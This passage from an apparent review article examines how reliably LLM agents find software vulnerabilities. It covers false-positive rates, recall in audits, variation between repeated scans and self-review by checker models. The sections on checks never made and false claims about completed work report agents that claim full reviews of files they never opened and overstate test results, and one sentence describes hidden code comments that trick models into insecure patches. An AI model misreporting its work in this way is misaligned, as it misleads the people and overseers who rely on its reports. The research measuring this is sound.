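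Garrity's point about severity is harder to answer. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers can therefore have agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high-or-critical ratings. In the May sample, the security firms agreed with 69% of those ratings among valid findings. The samples differ, but a lower figure for maintainers makes sense because they know their software better than the firms do.

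Part of the gap could arise even if the model didn't generally exaggerate severity. Anthropic prioritises findings with high ratings, so the sample favours cases where the model happened to rate too high, and a second opinion on those cases will tend to be lower. The sample is also biased in the model's favour, because maintainers usually assign a severity when they publish an advisory, and they are less likely to publish one for a bug they consider trivial. Curl's 36 "just bugs", for example, will never get a severity rating from the project.

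Many of Garrity's questions are about whether the affected component is reachable, whether someone had already found the flaw, and whether it lies outside the project's security boundary. The true-positive rate is not designed to measure these things. Eighteen of the published findings had a patch before Anthropic reported them. A security firm could correctly call all eighteen real bugs, but reporting them would not have helped the maintainers.

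### Microsoft's MDASH

In May 2026, Microsoft announced a vulnerability finder codenamed MDASH, which uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each candidate, and a final stage tries to trigger the flaw where possible. By the time of the announcement, MDASH had helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them rated Critical.

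The main evidence on false positives in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* is a test of MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver the company uses to interview security researchers. The driver's developers had deliberately put 21 vulnerabilities into it, including use-after-frees, mishandled integers and locking errors. MDASH, with its default settings, found all 21 and reported no false positives.

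The test's one real strength is that Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But it was a single run, and 21 correct findings out of 21 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, using the same kind of 95% interval as for curl. The driver also contains many planted faults, so the result is a poor guide to precision across Windows, where faults are much rarer.

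Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to test whether it would rediscover flaws that the company had since confirmed. Its recall was 96% of 28 cases in `clfs.sys`, which handles log files, and 100% of 7 cases in the networking component `tcpip.sys`. Microsoft built the agents partly from research on past CVEs and their patches, so the test is fair only if that research excluded these 35 cases. Microsoft cautions that the results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

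A score of 88.45% on the public benchmark CyberGym is even less informative about false alarms. In the version Microsoft used, each of the 1,507 tasks gives the agent vulnerable source code and a general description of the flaw, and the agent must produce an input that triggers it. Since every task contains a real vulnerability and the agent knows roughly what it is, an agent that imagines flaws in sound code would not lose points for doing so. Anthropic cites CyberGym as evidence that LLMs have improved rapidly, with scores rising from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, but these scores have the same limitation.

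iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* identifies the important omissions. Microsoft did not publish false-positive rates for MDASH on real code, or the number of candidate findings behind the 16 CVEs. If the system produced 20 candidates, its output would be remarkably precise. If it produced 2,000, the precision would depend on how many of the others were real bugs and on whether the system or a person had rejected them.

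In a pilot with GitHub, Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). At most about 5% of the raw findings became reports, but the rest weren't necessarily false, since merging duplicates can shrink a list considerably.

Microsoft's researchers used MDASH to look for bugs in Linux and sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers. Zhang (2026) counts 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. If each fix belongs to a different report, the developers had merged fixes for 64% of the reports by November. This is a minimum for the share that was correct, and the final share may be higher because kernel developers can take a long time to respond. But researchers had already investigated these reports, so MDASH's own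 output could be much less precise.

### Other users of Mythos

Anthropic's May update includes results from other organisations, but no rates that can be compared with curl's. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. This is encouraging because Cloudflare knows its own code and threat model, but the update doesn't give the false-positive rate for either Mythos or the human testers.

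XBOW, which makes AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, praised the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" on a token-for-token basis, meaning relative to the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads or writes. A model could do better on such a measure by using fewer tokens, even if no larger share of its findings were correct.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. These are probably the best-supported findings of the three, since Mozilla's own developers decided to fix them. Calculating precision would also require the number of findings the developers examined and rejected.

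## Checks that are incomplete or never made

An agent misses a fault if it reads the code without noticing the problem, or if it never opens the relevant file. It may also claim to have made a check that it didn't, and other people may then think that check is unnecessary.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted a disabled fraud alarm in one of 100 configuration files for a cloud system and asked agents to review the system's security. In one run, Claude Fable 5 opened 78 of the files but claimed to have read them all. It missed the disabled alarm, which was in one of the 22 files it had skipped. In another run, the same model opened 85 files, including the one with the alarm, but still didn't mention the alarm. It did disclose that it had only searched some parts of the system for specific problems.

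A review may fail to report a broken alarm because the agent never saw the fault or because it overlooked it, and only the log of the agent's tool calls shows which happened. A review of a system with a working alarm would also contain no such finding. Running the code doesn't resolve this ambiguity because, as *Code-Augur* (2026) points out, agents run code to test the faults they suspect, which leaves their judgments that other code is safe untested.

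### Faults that the model overlooks

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs and records the conditions each branch places on them. A solver then searches for concrete values that satisfy the conditions along a path and make the program fail.

*Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) applied CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, to 11 open-source web applications with 1.16 million lines of code. CrossHair needs a model of the database and a contract for each function. The contract states what inputs the function accepts and what it should return. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the database models and the contracts for 5,406 functions, and CrossHair then searched for inputs that broke a contract. A separate agent judged whether the application was at fault, and a bug counted only if a test reproduced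 it in the unmodified application.

For comparison, the same model looked for bugs by reading the 1,429 files that contained those functions. Four subagents checked each file for logic errors, edge cases, data integrity problems and poor error handling, and a verifier screened their findings. This direct approach found 1,824 bugs. CrossHair found 221, and the agent noticed another 829 while writing the contracts. But the direct approach missed 73 of the bugs CrossHair found, or a third.

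The bugs CrossHair found were mostly crashes on unusual values that pass the application's checks, such as empty strings, missing fields and control characters. For example, the chat server Zulip doesn't limit the length of a new password set through its API, but the library that rates the password's strength raises an error above 100 characters, so a 108-character password causes a server error. Both the direct approach and the agent writing the contracts missed this bug and a crash on the malformed web address `//[`. Since subagents examined every file, the model probably read most of this code and overlooked the faults.

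The direct approach may have missed more than 73 bugs. The study counts bugs by function, and for 738 of the 1,824 bugs it credits the direct approach without checking that both methods had found the same bug. Some of the 1,824 are also debatable. One of the researchers rated 50 bugs from each approach without knowing which was which, and judged 70% of the direct approach's bugs real, against 72% for the pipeline with CrossHair. Only 14% of the functions CrossHair flagged had a real bug, so it can't replace reading the code. But using the whole pipeline and the direct approach together found 17% more bugs than the direct approach alone.

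A model may also read what it expects instead of what is there. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single mathematical proof with a flawed step. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated that step in its correct form and so had no error to report. The researchers offer this only as an interpretation, but a reviewer could easily make the same mistake with familiar code.

### Files that the agent never opens

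Granberry and colleagues' software sent every file to the model, but agents that choose what to read can miss a lot more. Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models on OverclaimBench, which consists of three code reviews and two document reviews. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unopened.

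Agents reported a planted fault 83% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 2% otherwise. Together with the overall totals, these rates imply that about 80% of the missed faults were in material the agents had not fully read.

The files fit easily in each model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). The smallest project, a billing service, took up only 3.5% of the smallest window among the proprietary models. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, so the 68% figure is a poor estimate for everyday reviews.

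Code size still seems to affect which vulnerabilities agents miss. Li and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities Claude Code and Codex missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they caught. File length had little effect on IRIS, which uses a static analyser to trace data through the code.

Evidence on long prompts is less clear. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on pull requests. When they saw just the diff, the models caught 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse with a 2,500-token prompt that included details such as test signatures than with a 2,000-token prompt containing just the diff and a summary. Kumar suggests that long contexts dilute the model's attention, but 2,500 tokens is very short for these models, so the type of material added may matter more than its length.

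*SoK* (2025) found no effect of a fault's position within a function, and its results suggest that longer functions may even be easier. But a function is much shorter than a codebase, so position could still matter when a model has read hundreds of files.

### Recall in audits

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, so their owners commission audits before release. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark built from about 120 serious vulnerabilities in 40 earlier audits. In one part, an agent audits the code and gets credit for each of those vulnerabilities that it reports. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stopped after finding a single issue.

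*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with 26 combinations of models and agent software. The rankings changed, but the best result stayed almost the same. The paper also tested eight combinations on 22 real attacks from after the models' release. Recall was higher on these, perhaps because each case had only one flaw, so agents could stop after finding it without missing others.

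OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, says that at least four of EVMbench's high-severity vulnerabilities are not exploitable in practice. Removing four of the 120 vulnerabilities would move the original best score from 45.6% to between 44% and 47%, depending on whether the agent had reported them, so invalid entries on this scale don't explain the low recall.

The models in those tests are now several generations old. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit*, published in November 2026 by the audit firm Dedaub, reports a more recent test, in which agents audited code from eight of the firm's past audits. Those audits had found 61 serious bugs. On the six audits of Solidity contracts, the median agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June. Across all eight, at least one agent found 6 of the 8 critical bugs and 11 of the 14 high-severity ones, but only 15 of the 39 medium ones.

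The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. Counting those, the auditors found 79% of the 77 known serious bugs, and all the agents together found 62%. Dedaub sells human audits, but it also published the results that favour the agents.

The figures are similar for ordinary software. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) tested their own system and three others on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, with 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed. Their system found 33, OpenAI's security scanner found 22, an open-source one from Anthropic found 15 and one from Visa found 3. The systems used different models, and theirs also reported the most findings. Twenty-one of the vulnerabilities were missed by every system, four of them because they were in files that none of the systems could parse.

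| Test | Code | Best recall by one system |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, original | Smart contracts from past audits | 45.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | The same contracts | 47.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Contracts that attackers exploited | 65% |
| Mansouri | Solidity contracts from six audits | 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | wolfSSL | 52% |

Sashiko's 53% on kernel bugs is in the same range. These scores are not directly comparable. Each was measured against an incomplete list of faults, and even the best systems missed at least a third of those listed.

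### How much repeated scans differ

Two scans of the same code by the same model can produce quite different findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed vulnerabilities in one run and 115 in another, but only 82 appeared in both. The two runs found 160 in total, so a user who ran only one scan would have missed 21% or 28% of them, depending on which scan they ran.

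Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found that correct results were more stable than others across repeated scans. They had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. Of the 158 findings that matched those of the security company Snyk's own static analyser, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five and 80 appeared once. The small projects and familiar vulnerabilities may explain why the matching findings recurred so often.

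The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast, because a finding only had to name the same type of vulnerability to match the analyser's, while two unmatched findings also had to agree on the file and line to count as the same.

A finding that recurs across runs may still be wrong. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a mock function that only logs the query and returns an empty list. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that appears to be real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. Misses can recur too. Path traversal flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended directory, and in the largest project Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every known one in all five runs.

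Wu and colleagues' system scanned the image library Pillow ten times, giving the model gpt-5-mini the same 8,115 code locations each time. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 distinct findings appeared in all ten. Almost all the differences arose because the model judged the same code faulty in one scan and harmless in another, rather than because of changes in coverage. The researchers did not run the code to confirm any of these findings.

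Pillow's developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, and only five were in locations that the model examined. A typical scan reported one of the five, and all ten scans together reported four. Further scans could not find the other 16, because they were outside the locations given to the model.

Coverage also varies when agents choose what to read. *Antaeus* (2026) reports that, over three runs, agents exploring a repository found a given confirmed vulnerability less than 60% of the time on average. Its own system, which examines every function under consideration, found it more than 85% of the time.

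Different models overlap even less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo in which Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scanned the same three projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by a single model. Some of this lack of overlap must come from ordinary variation between runs, so the result doesn't show that each model has its own blind spots.

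### False claims about completed work

Smyth and colleagues cite an April 2025 investigation by the research organisation Transluce, which examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, as early evidence that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. But the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

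The results for all 12 models were:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Skipped files without disclosing it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

At most 366 of the 775 claims of a complete review (47%) were true, because only 366 agents opened all the files. An LLM judged which reports made such a claim, but it gave the same verdict in eight repeated assessments for 91% of the incomplete runs. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most faults, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

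A report can mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. That was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

Dividing the work among subagents helps to some extent. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the share of planted faults reported rose from 50% to 70%. The share of all reviews that the models left incomplete without disclosing it fell from 46% to just over 30%. However, the models didn't disclose the gap in 94% of the reviews that were still incomplete, compared with 81% without subagents.

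Coding agents also make false claims about their work in everyday programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' logs and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work achieved, 6% misreported the result of a check, and 4% misreported what actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

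Agents thus seem to invent tests less often than they exaggerate the results of real ones. But this sample contains only claims that a user questioned, and few users would question a plausible claim that the tests passed.

AI companies now track the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, the safety reports published with each model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

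### Measuring coverage

Suppose an agent claims to have reviewed all 400 files of a project, but the tool log shows that it opened only 250 (62.5%), so its claim is false for the other 150. The developers had planted ten faults in the copy they gave the agent, and it reported six of them and nothing else.

Its recall on the planted faults is 60%, which is the product of two shares:

recall = share of faults in opened files × share of those faults reported.

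If seven of the ten faults were in files the agent opened, this is 7/10 × 6/7. The agent overlooked one fault and missed three because it never opened the files containing them, so the developers should first make it open the remaining files. If all ten were in opened files, the agent overlooked four, and opening more files would not have helped.

An agent can open a file without reading all of it. On OverclaimBench, 18% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines. Developers should therefore also compare the functions the agent claims to have checked with the lines that appeared in its tool output, including the output its subagents received. A file name in a search result doesn't count as reading the file.

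An LLM can do part of this comparison. Yang and colleagues' detector checks each claim in a report against the log, guided by a list of common types of false claim. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

Planted faults also need checking. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each fault when given only the relevant files, and no longer reported it after they repaired the code. Ten faults are too few to measure recall precisely. If a model finds six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 26% to 88%.

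The developers can then repeat the scan. If the second run also opens 250 files and chooses them independently, the two runs together will cover about 344 of the 400. If it opens the same 250, the total will stay at 250, and the developers can see this in the log.

The overlap between two runs also gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both missed. The estimated total number of vulnerabilities is the number of findings in the first run times the number in the second, divided by the number in both. For GLM-5.3 that is 127 × 115 / 82, or about 178, which is 18 more than the two runs found together. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. Because both runs tend to miss the hard ones, the estimate is usually too low, and it can't account for vulnerabilities in files that neither run opened.

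With a recall of 60%, a report with no findings is only mildly reassuring. If the project had a 50% chance of containing one serious fault before the review, it still has a 29% chance afterwards, assuming real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the fault could only be in one of the 150 unopened files, the chance is still 50%.

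## Whether a model catches its own false findings

Many review tools have a model check findings before a person sees them, often the same model that produced them. Mythos had itself "confirmed" the five vulnerabilities it reported in curl, but the curl team accepted only one. A check can pass a false finding or reject a real one, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers.

### Two numbers for a checker

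The keep rate is the share of real findings that a checker keeps, and the rejection rate is the share of false findings that it rejects. Suppose that a model reports 100 findings, of which 20 are real:

| Checker | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Keeps 96% of real findings, rejects 25% of false ones | 19.2 | 60 | 24% |
| Keeps 90% of real findings, rejects 90% of false ones | 18 | 8 | 69% |

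A checker that approves nearly every finding loses almost no real ones but hardly improves precision. Given 20 real findings and 80 false ones, a checker that judges 90% of each correctly loses two real findings and removes 72 false ones.

If *k* is the keep rate and *j* the rejection rate, a check multiplies the odds that a finding is real by *k* / (1 − *j*). The odds in the example start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The factor is 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28 for the lenient checker and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for the better one. Rejecting many findings doesn't show that a check works, because a checker that discards half of the findings at random has a factor of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and leaves precision at 20%.

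The rates of 96% and 25% are realistic for older models. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 14 models as judges of LLM-written feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled about 6,000 feedback items from six of the models. Most of the judges kept over 96% of the valid items but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones, even though about a fifth of the invalid items referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate, 53.5%, and the lowest keep rate, 83.8%. In the example above, those rates would raise precision to 31% and lose about three real findings.

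Overall accuracy would have hidden this weakness. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would have been right about 91% of the time. These rates don't measure how well today's models review their own findings, because the models judged both their own feedback and each other's, and current models may do much better.

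### What the checker sees

Self-review takes several forms, which differ mainly in how much of the earlier work the model sees:

| Form of self-review | What the model sees besides the code |
|---|---|
| Asking "are you sure?" in the same session | The finding and everything that led to it |
| Repeated rounds of review | Usually the results of earlier rounds |
| A new session with the finding and its reasoning | The claim and the argument for it |
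| A new session with only the claim | The claim |

The argument for a finding can mislead a checker even if every statement in it is true. For the false warning about `session_touch` in the invented web server, the model might argue that the function uses `s` without testing it, that `session_find` returns NULL when there is no matching session, and that the server can therefore crash. A checker can confirm both premises in the code and approve the finding, because the argument leaves out that the caller tests for NULL before calling `session_touch`. A checker that gets only the claim that `session_touch` can crash has to work out how a null pointer would get there, which leads it to the caller.

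A checker that sees only the claim, without the argument for it, probably rejects more false findings, but it may also reject more real ones. Some real vulnerabilities depend on a long chain of calls, which the checker may fail to rediscover.

Even the claim alone can influence a model's verdict. In one experiment, Shahriar and colleagues told models that an earlier analysis had marked a function as safe or as vulnerable. Six of the eight models moved towards that verdict. OpenAI's model tended to move away from it, and Mistral's response depended on how firmly the verdict was worded. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool*, cues like this mainly change how readily a model flags code, not how well it tells good code from bad. A finding is an earlier verdict of "vulnerable", so checking it in a new session removes only part of the influence.

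Asking a model "are you sure?" hints at a mistake, which may lead it to drop real findings along with false ones. A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Song also cites later work by Tsui on 14 open models without special training in reasoning. These models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. They are much weaker than current models, but the comparison suggests that models can criticise the same text more easily in a new session.

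### Song's experiments

Song tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts (10 Python functions, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every artifact in four ways, three times each, for a total of 360 reviews. These are the artifacts that Song later reused in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
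|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The 1.5-point gap between a review in a new session and a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Showing the new session the original request seemed to make the review worse, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.057).

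The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that a new session significantly beat a single same-session review (p = 0.008) with a medium effect size (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, was 0.52). But that test used only the first of the three runs, and the new session did not come first in either of the others. While auditing the records, Song found that 92% of the finding descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that they were genuine model output and excluded the run. If Song had included it, the difference would still have been significant (p = 0.043). Agarwal cites the original figure in support of using reviewers with a fresh context.

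Even the clear result may not be due to the new session alone. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the artifacts, while the new-session reviews were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program matched keywords against a Korean list of errors, which would put English reviews at a disadvantage.

Song avoided most of this problem in a second experiment, in which nearly all the output was in Korean. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same model and artifacts to compare a single review in a new session with three two-round versions. The reviewer in the second round saw the artifact and either nothing else, questions raised after the first round, or those questions with answers from a session playing the author. The averages per artifact were:

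| Review | Planted errors found | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 30% | 53% | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20% | 61% | 0.303 |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 20% | 59% | 0.293 |
| Second round with nothing else | 3.10 | 9.70 | 17% | 62% | 0.263 |

(The scores are higher than in the first experiment because Song changed the program that matched findings to planted errors.)

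Two rounds of review found slightly more errors but produced many more false positives, 62% more in the version with questions and answers. F1 dropped significantly in that version (p < 0.001, d = −0.59), and the drop was larger when the second reviewer saw nothing from the first round (d = −0.97). With questions and answers, the second round added about nine false positives for every new planted error it found, and in half of the artifacts it found no new planted errors.

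Song attributes this to "false positive pressure". Once a review has found the obvious errors, asking for new ones leads the model to report weak or imaginary ones. In one review of a Python function, the second round produced seven new findings, only one of which was genuine. The others included speculation about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. In a pilot, some reviewers also started criticising the author's answers instead of the artifact. In that version, a stricter prompt reduced the average number of false positives only slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5.

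However, the second round looked for new errors, and the scores combine the findings of both rounds, so the second round could add false findings but not remove any. The experiment is therefore good evidence against repeatedly asking a model what else is wrong, but it provides little evidence on asking whether an existing finding is right. Some of the "false positives" may also have been real defects that nobody had planted.

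Song did try one method that could remove findings, a vote that kept only those reported by at least two of three independent reviews. The vote reached an F1 of 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for a single review. Song tested the vote's advantage only against the version with questions and answers, so the gain over a single review may be due to chance.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

Models can also judge their own recent output too generously. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10 models, partly on code. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated how likely the patch was to be correct, and the project's tests showed whether it worked.

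When the patch appeared in a new session as something the user had supplied, the model rated a working patch higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In those two cases, the ratings rose mostly for patches that failed.

In another test, comments hidden in the code tricked models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was part of its own earlier output. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help, but moving the patch to a new session largely avoided the problem.

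Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias came mainly from the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches in the same position in the conversation, the ratings were again about 99% reliable. A self-check could therefore score very well on a fixed set of examples and perform much worse in practice.

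Labels can matter more when there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate their own and each other's choices. Without labels, the models did not favour their own choices after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between choices. But selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", no matter which model had made them. Leaving the source of a finding out of the prompt takes no extra work and avoids this effect.

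A model can also appear to favour its own answers because it has limited ability to assess the quality of answers. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues, which attributes almost 90% of observed self-preference to this limitation. A model that can't identify what makes another answer better may write the weaker one and also prefer it. Similarly, a model that lacks information about a documented behaviour might report it as a vulnerability and then confirm the report.

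None of these experiments tested how models judge their own bug reports. If models are lenient towards those reports too, they would keep false findings and so report more, whereas leniency towards their own code leads them to miss faults and report fewer.

AI products often review code they wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 208,145 pull requests that one AI product both wrote and reviewed, and 45,269 that one product wrote and another reviewed. Three of the four products they compared left more comments on their own code, by 58–65% on average, but a small number of heavily reviewed pull requests accounted for most of the difference. These results don't rule out leniency toward a product's own code, because the pull requests differed and the study didn't measure whether the comments were correct.

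### GitHub's separate audit pass

The Taskflow Agent, an open-source tool from GitHub's security research team, splits an audit into tasks with separate contexts. GitHub first used it to triage alerts from static analysers and found about 30 real vulnerabilities that way. The later audit version follows the same process, except that a model also produces the "alerts".

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a process in which the model first divides a project into components and records what each is for, what users may do and where untrusted input enters. The model then suggests likely types of vulnerability for each component, with instructions not to investigate them yet. A new session investigates each suggestion. Its prompt describes the suggestions as unverified and allows the model to conclude that there is no security issue. To report a vulnerability, the model must give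 the file and line numbers, a realistic attack and what the attacker would gain.

In one case, the model found that users with read-only access to a document could make an editable copy of it. It dismissed the issue because those users could also copy and paste the text.

Across about 40 repositories, most of them web applications, the numbers were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,003 |
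| Marked as vulnerabilities by the audit | 139 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 91 |
| Of these, could not be reproduced by GitHub's researchers | 20 |
| Real but of low severity | 52 |
| Worth reporting | 19 |

The final list had a precision of 78% when low-severity issues were counted as real, and 21% when only issues worth reporting were. GitHub considers none of the 20 false positives hallucinations, because each had sound evidence in the code. Some attacks failed because of protections outside the code, such as those in browsers. In other cases, the model misread the code by overlooking one of several layers of authentication.

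Most suggestions were only ideas about where to look, such as weak access control in a particular component, so rejecting one usually meant that the model had looked and found nothing. The 864 rejections therefore shouldn't all be counted as false findings that the model caught. GitHub also doesn't report how many of the rejected suggestions were real. If duplicates were evenly spread, the 139 marked vulnerabilities included about 108 real ones. If another 50 real ones were among the rejected suggestions, the audit kept only 68% of the real vulnerabilities it had suggested.

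A filter that GitHub added later is closer to self-review, because it examines findings the audit has already made. It removed roughly half of the low-severity findings, but also a couple of borderline ones that GitHub had reported. If it removed 26 of the 52 low-severity findings and 2 of the 19 reported ones, the share worth reporting among the reproducible findings would rise from 27% to about 40%. GitHub based the filter on what it learned from these results, so the filter may do worse on new projects. The team preferred a more inclusive list to avoid missing anything serious.

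### Slips and mistaken beliefs

The best argument for self-review is that it uses few tokens. Song estimates that a review in a new session takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work. Checking a security finding can take more because the model may have to open several files, but the tokens usually still cost less than a maintainer's time. Even the lenient checker in the example removes 20 of the 80 false findings and loses less than one real finding.

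A second look can also catch slips, which are mistakes that a model makes on one attempt but not on another. Slips seem to be common. In the repeated scans of the image library Pillow, the model often classified the same code as faulty in one scan and harmless in the next. But a second look is much less useful when the error comes from a mistaken assumption about the code, because the model will probably make the same assumption again.

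Suppose that half of the 80 false findings are slips and half come from mistaken beliefs. Each check rejects 90% of the slips and 10% of the mistaken beliefs, and keeps 90% of the real findings:

| | Real findings | Slips | Mistaken beliefs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| After one check | 18 | 4 | 36 | 31% |
| After two checks | 16.2 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 33% |

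The first check removes half of the false findings. The second removes only 18% of the rest, because nearly all of those come from mistaken beliefs. It also removes almost two more real findings.

Repeated judgments by one model tend to agree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between votes from the same model family on a test of judging answers, and found 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. By a standard formula, *n* votes with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Three Qwen3 votes are therefore equivalent to barely more than one independent vote, and three MiniMax votes to about 1.3. The correlation may differ for vulnerability findings, where a checker can look up more code.

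Song's first paper is itself an example of the benefits and limits of self-review. A new session of the model found 15 errors in the draft, including two serious inconsistencies in the numbers. It missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which another new session caught. The published version still falsely stated that the four review methods ranked the same in all three runs, and it attributed figures to Tsui's paper that weren't in it.

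New information can correct a mistaken belief that another look at the same material can't. The agent that checked the Wasmtime report found the error by comparing versions of the Rust documentation. Agents told to refute a finding, or models from other developers, may assess it differently, and running the code tests the claim directly. In Agarwal's project, ten agents unanimously confirmed a reported flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A session with a fresh context then compiled the library and ran a test, which showed that the flaw did not exist.

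## Checking findings with other agents and other models

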